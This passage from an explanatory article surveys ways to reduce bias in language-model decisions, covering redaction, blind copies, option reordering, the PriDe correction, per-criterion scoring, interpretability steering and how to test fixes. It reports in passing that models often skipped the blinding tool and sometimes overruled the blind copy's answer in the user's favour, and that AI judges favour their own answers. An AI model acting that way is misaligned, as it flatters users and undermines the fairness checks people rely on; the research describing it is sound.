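For the last row of the table, the researchers added a redacted version of the case to the conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The group differences were no longer detectable, but the answers were still far from the blind ones, with GPT-4.1 now leaning too far toward yes and Qwen too far toward no.

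### Hiding, removing and reordering information

Leaving out race and gender worked better. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sends a question to a fresh copy of itself, which can't see the conversation. If the question omits these details, the copy can't respond to them.

The models did not use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never consulted one. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in its questions to the copy, but a third of those questions revealed the gender through a pronoun. In tests with users' opinions, the models also sometimes overruled the copy's answer in the user's favour. A developer who wants blind decisions would do better to redact every case with ordinary software and use only the model's answer to the redacted version.

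Redaction suits information that should have no effect on the choice. Brand names are harder to handle because they may carry real information. Hiding the name Spectrum, for instance, also hides what kind of internet connection the company mainly sells. A developer could replace the name with the facts behind it, such as the type of connection, the failure rate or the length of the warranty. The typed decision models had a similar problem. Removing option names protected Laya from misleading names, but in another test, replacing informative names with letters halved its accuracy.

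Material outside the user's criteria can often be left out. In the charger task, the listed prices and specifications determine the answer, so the model doesn't need to see reviews of the packaging. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu suggest having one step collect the relevant facts and record their sources, then having a separate call in a fresh context decide from those facts. They haven't tested this design, and the first step could drop or distort a fact that matters. Even perfect filtering wouldn't prevent the errors the models make when they see no reviews.

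Rewriting every description in the same plain style should in theory remove vivid wording. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI judges, which tend to prefer their own answers. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but that paraphrasing away all the stylistic cues could reverse it. A rewriting step might therefore introduce a new bias, and it could also change the facts. A uniform layout is not enough either, since the "Overall Pick" badge still had a large effect in the text-only version of ACES, so the developer would have to delete that field.

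Deleting too much information can increase bias. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the descriptions and input details of competing online services with random text, Gemini's choices became more concentrated. Its bias toward particular services was about 0.42, compared with 0.365 in the main experiment. With less information, the model evidently relied on other cues.

A developer can correct for the effect of position by asking the model several times with the options in different orders. A single random order is fair to sellers over many purchases, but it can still bias each buyer's choice. Averaging over every order removes this bias but can take many runs, since three options have six possible orders and five have 120. Rotating a list of five so that each option takes each position once needs only five runs. Shuffling doesn't correct other errors, such as the decoy effect, which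 remained when Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders of their candidates.

Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model, Qwen3 14B, list the tools that can handle a request, and then have software pick one at random. They tested the filter on 1,000 requests with eight tools each, of which two to five were suitable. It found 88.6% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it listed were suitable. With GPT-4.1 mini, the method cut the bias toward particular services from 0.338 to 0.108 and toward particular positions from 0.422 to 0.079.

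A random draw makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable. One weather service still got less than its share, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using it even when it was the only one available. If so, giving that service an equal share would cause more requests to fail. When the options differ in price or quality, the user wants the best suitable one, and a random draw ignores those differences. The filter could still help, because a model could list the chargers that meet every requirement and software could then pick the cheapest.

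### Scoring the options

Software can also correct a model's answers after the model has given them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who found that models favour certain answer letters, proposed a correction called PriDe. It reorders the options in a small sample of questions to estimate how much a model favours each letter regardless of content, then divides that preference out of the model's answers to the remaining questions.

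Suppose a model gives A 70% and B 30% when the two options are equally good. In a real comparison, it gives A 60% and B 40%. Dividing by the letter preferences gives 0.86 for A and 1.33 for B, which rescale to 39% and 61%, so B was the stronger option despite the model's preference for the letter A. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest PriDe when running every order isn't practical. It needs the model's answer probabilities, which weren't available for the version of GPT-4 they used, and it won't correct a preference for a badge or a famous brand.

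A buyer with clear criteria can have the model score each option on one criterion at a time. Software then combines the scores using weights the buyer fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to give an overall verdict. For example, a company choosing a supplier might score bids from 0 to 10 on each criterion and give cost a weight of 50, delivery 30 and support 20. If Supplier B's bid also offers drone footage of every delivery, the footage has no weight of its own because it isn't among the criteria.

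| Supplier | Cost (50) | Delivery (30) | Support (20) | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 73 |
| B, with drone footage | 6 | 7 | 8 | 67 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 9 | 68 |

Supplier A wins. If the model instead gave each bid one overall score, and the footage added 7 points to Supplier B's, B would win with 74 points.

Separate scoring doesn't give the footage its own score, but the footage can still influence B's three scores. If it makes the whole bid look more professional and adds one point to each, B's total rises by 10 points to 77, and B wins. Two extra points for delivery alone would tie B with A.

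To keep one criterion from affecting the score on another, the developer could have the model score each criterion in a fresh context, with only the relevant part of the bid. The prompt should define each score, such as 7 for delivering 95% of orders on time. Software can score the cost without a model. The buyer should set the scales before any bids arrive. If the cheapest bid always scores 10 and the most expensive 0, one extreme bid changes the other bids' cost scores and can act like a decoy even when no model is involved.

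Fixed weights also have drawbacks. A supplier that scores 10 for cost, 0 for delivery and 10 for support would total 70 and beat both B and C, so the buyer needs minimum scores as well. The footage might also be relevant, for example if deliveries often go missing. The buyer can then add proof of delivery as a criterion, as long as it applies to every supplier and the buyer sets its weight before reading the bids.

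No experiment found so far compares this method with a single overall verdict on the same bids, and the related evidence is mixed. In the study of Indian job applications, scores sometimes showed a difference that the yes-or-no verdicts did not. But the models also overlooked missing requirements, and changing the weights cannot correct a wrong score.

Researchers could test this directly with invented bids whose correct scores are known. The same model would judge the bids by both methods, with and without an irrelevant extra, and the researchers would count how often each method picked the right supplier under the buyer's weights.

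### Changing the model's internal state

In their 2025 paper *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions by changing the models' internal states directly. Prompts telling the models not to discriminate stopped working reliably once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, and gaps in interview rates between groups reached 12%. The researchers then found the directions in the models' internal states that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This typically reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, while the models largely kept their general performance. The method needs access to a model's internals, so an employer using a commercial model through its public interface can't apply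 it.

*Breaking the Mirror* applies a similar idea to AI judges, using steering to counter their preference for their own answers. A judge's own answer is sometimes the better one, so the dataset separates justified preferences from unjustified ones. Suppressing both would make the judge less biased but also less accurate.

It is less clear what an experimenter would neutralise to stop a model from overweighting unusual attributes, because whether an attribute is unusual depends on the other options. A clinical claim on a moisturiser is distinctive only if the rival products lack one, whereas an applicant's race doesn't depend on who else applies. Abassy and colleagues found a direction for striking properties, but changing it by realistic amounts barely affected which statements the models accepted. Removing it would probably achieve little in that task, and nobody seems to have tried it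 on product choices.

### Testing whether a fix works

A test of a fix has to measure the quality of the model's decisions as well as its bias, both with and without cues such as badges, famous brands or odd names. A model that chose at random would have no bias toward these cues, but it would choose badly.

In the charger experiment and related tasks, the right product had an average probability of about 91% with no reviews and 72% when reviews praised the wrong one. If a new prompt changed those figures to 73% and 72%, the effect of the reviews would fall from 19 points to 1, but shoppers would be no better off when there were reviews and much worse off when there weren't.

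The test should also include information that ought to change the decision, such as a safety recall of the cheapest charger. A model that ignored everything outside the product listing would handle the irrelevant reviews correctly but still recommend the recalled charger. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu likewise say that their two-step design should block irrelevant material but still respond to relevant new evidence. They also note that a good fix need not restore a model's original choices, since it might also improve the decisions the model makes without the cue.

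When no rule determines the right answer, a blind answer can serve as the benchmark, as it did for Christian and Mazor. Comparing group averages isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When the redacted version was in the same conversation, Christian and Mazor could no longer detect differences between groups, but individual answers were two to three times as far from the blind ones as they were with no instruction.

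Brands and badges can carry real information, so blind answers are a poor benchmark for them. A tester can instead use choices with an obvious answer, such as the ACES pages where eight products are identical except that one has a lower price, and check that the agent still chooses correctly after the fix. The tester should also re-estimate the weights on all the attributes. When Gemini was told that the user was price sensitive, its weight on ratings collapsed, and someone who checked only the badge would have missed this.

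Finally, the test needs to include cases that the developer didn't use to design the fix. A developer who had tried the decoy warning on GPT-4 only for house cleaners and social psychologists would have concluded that it worked.
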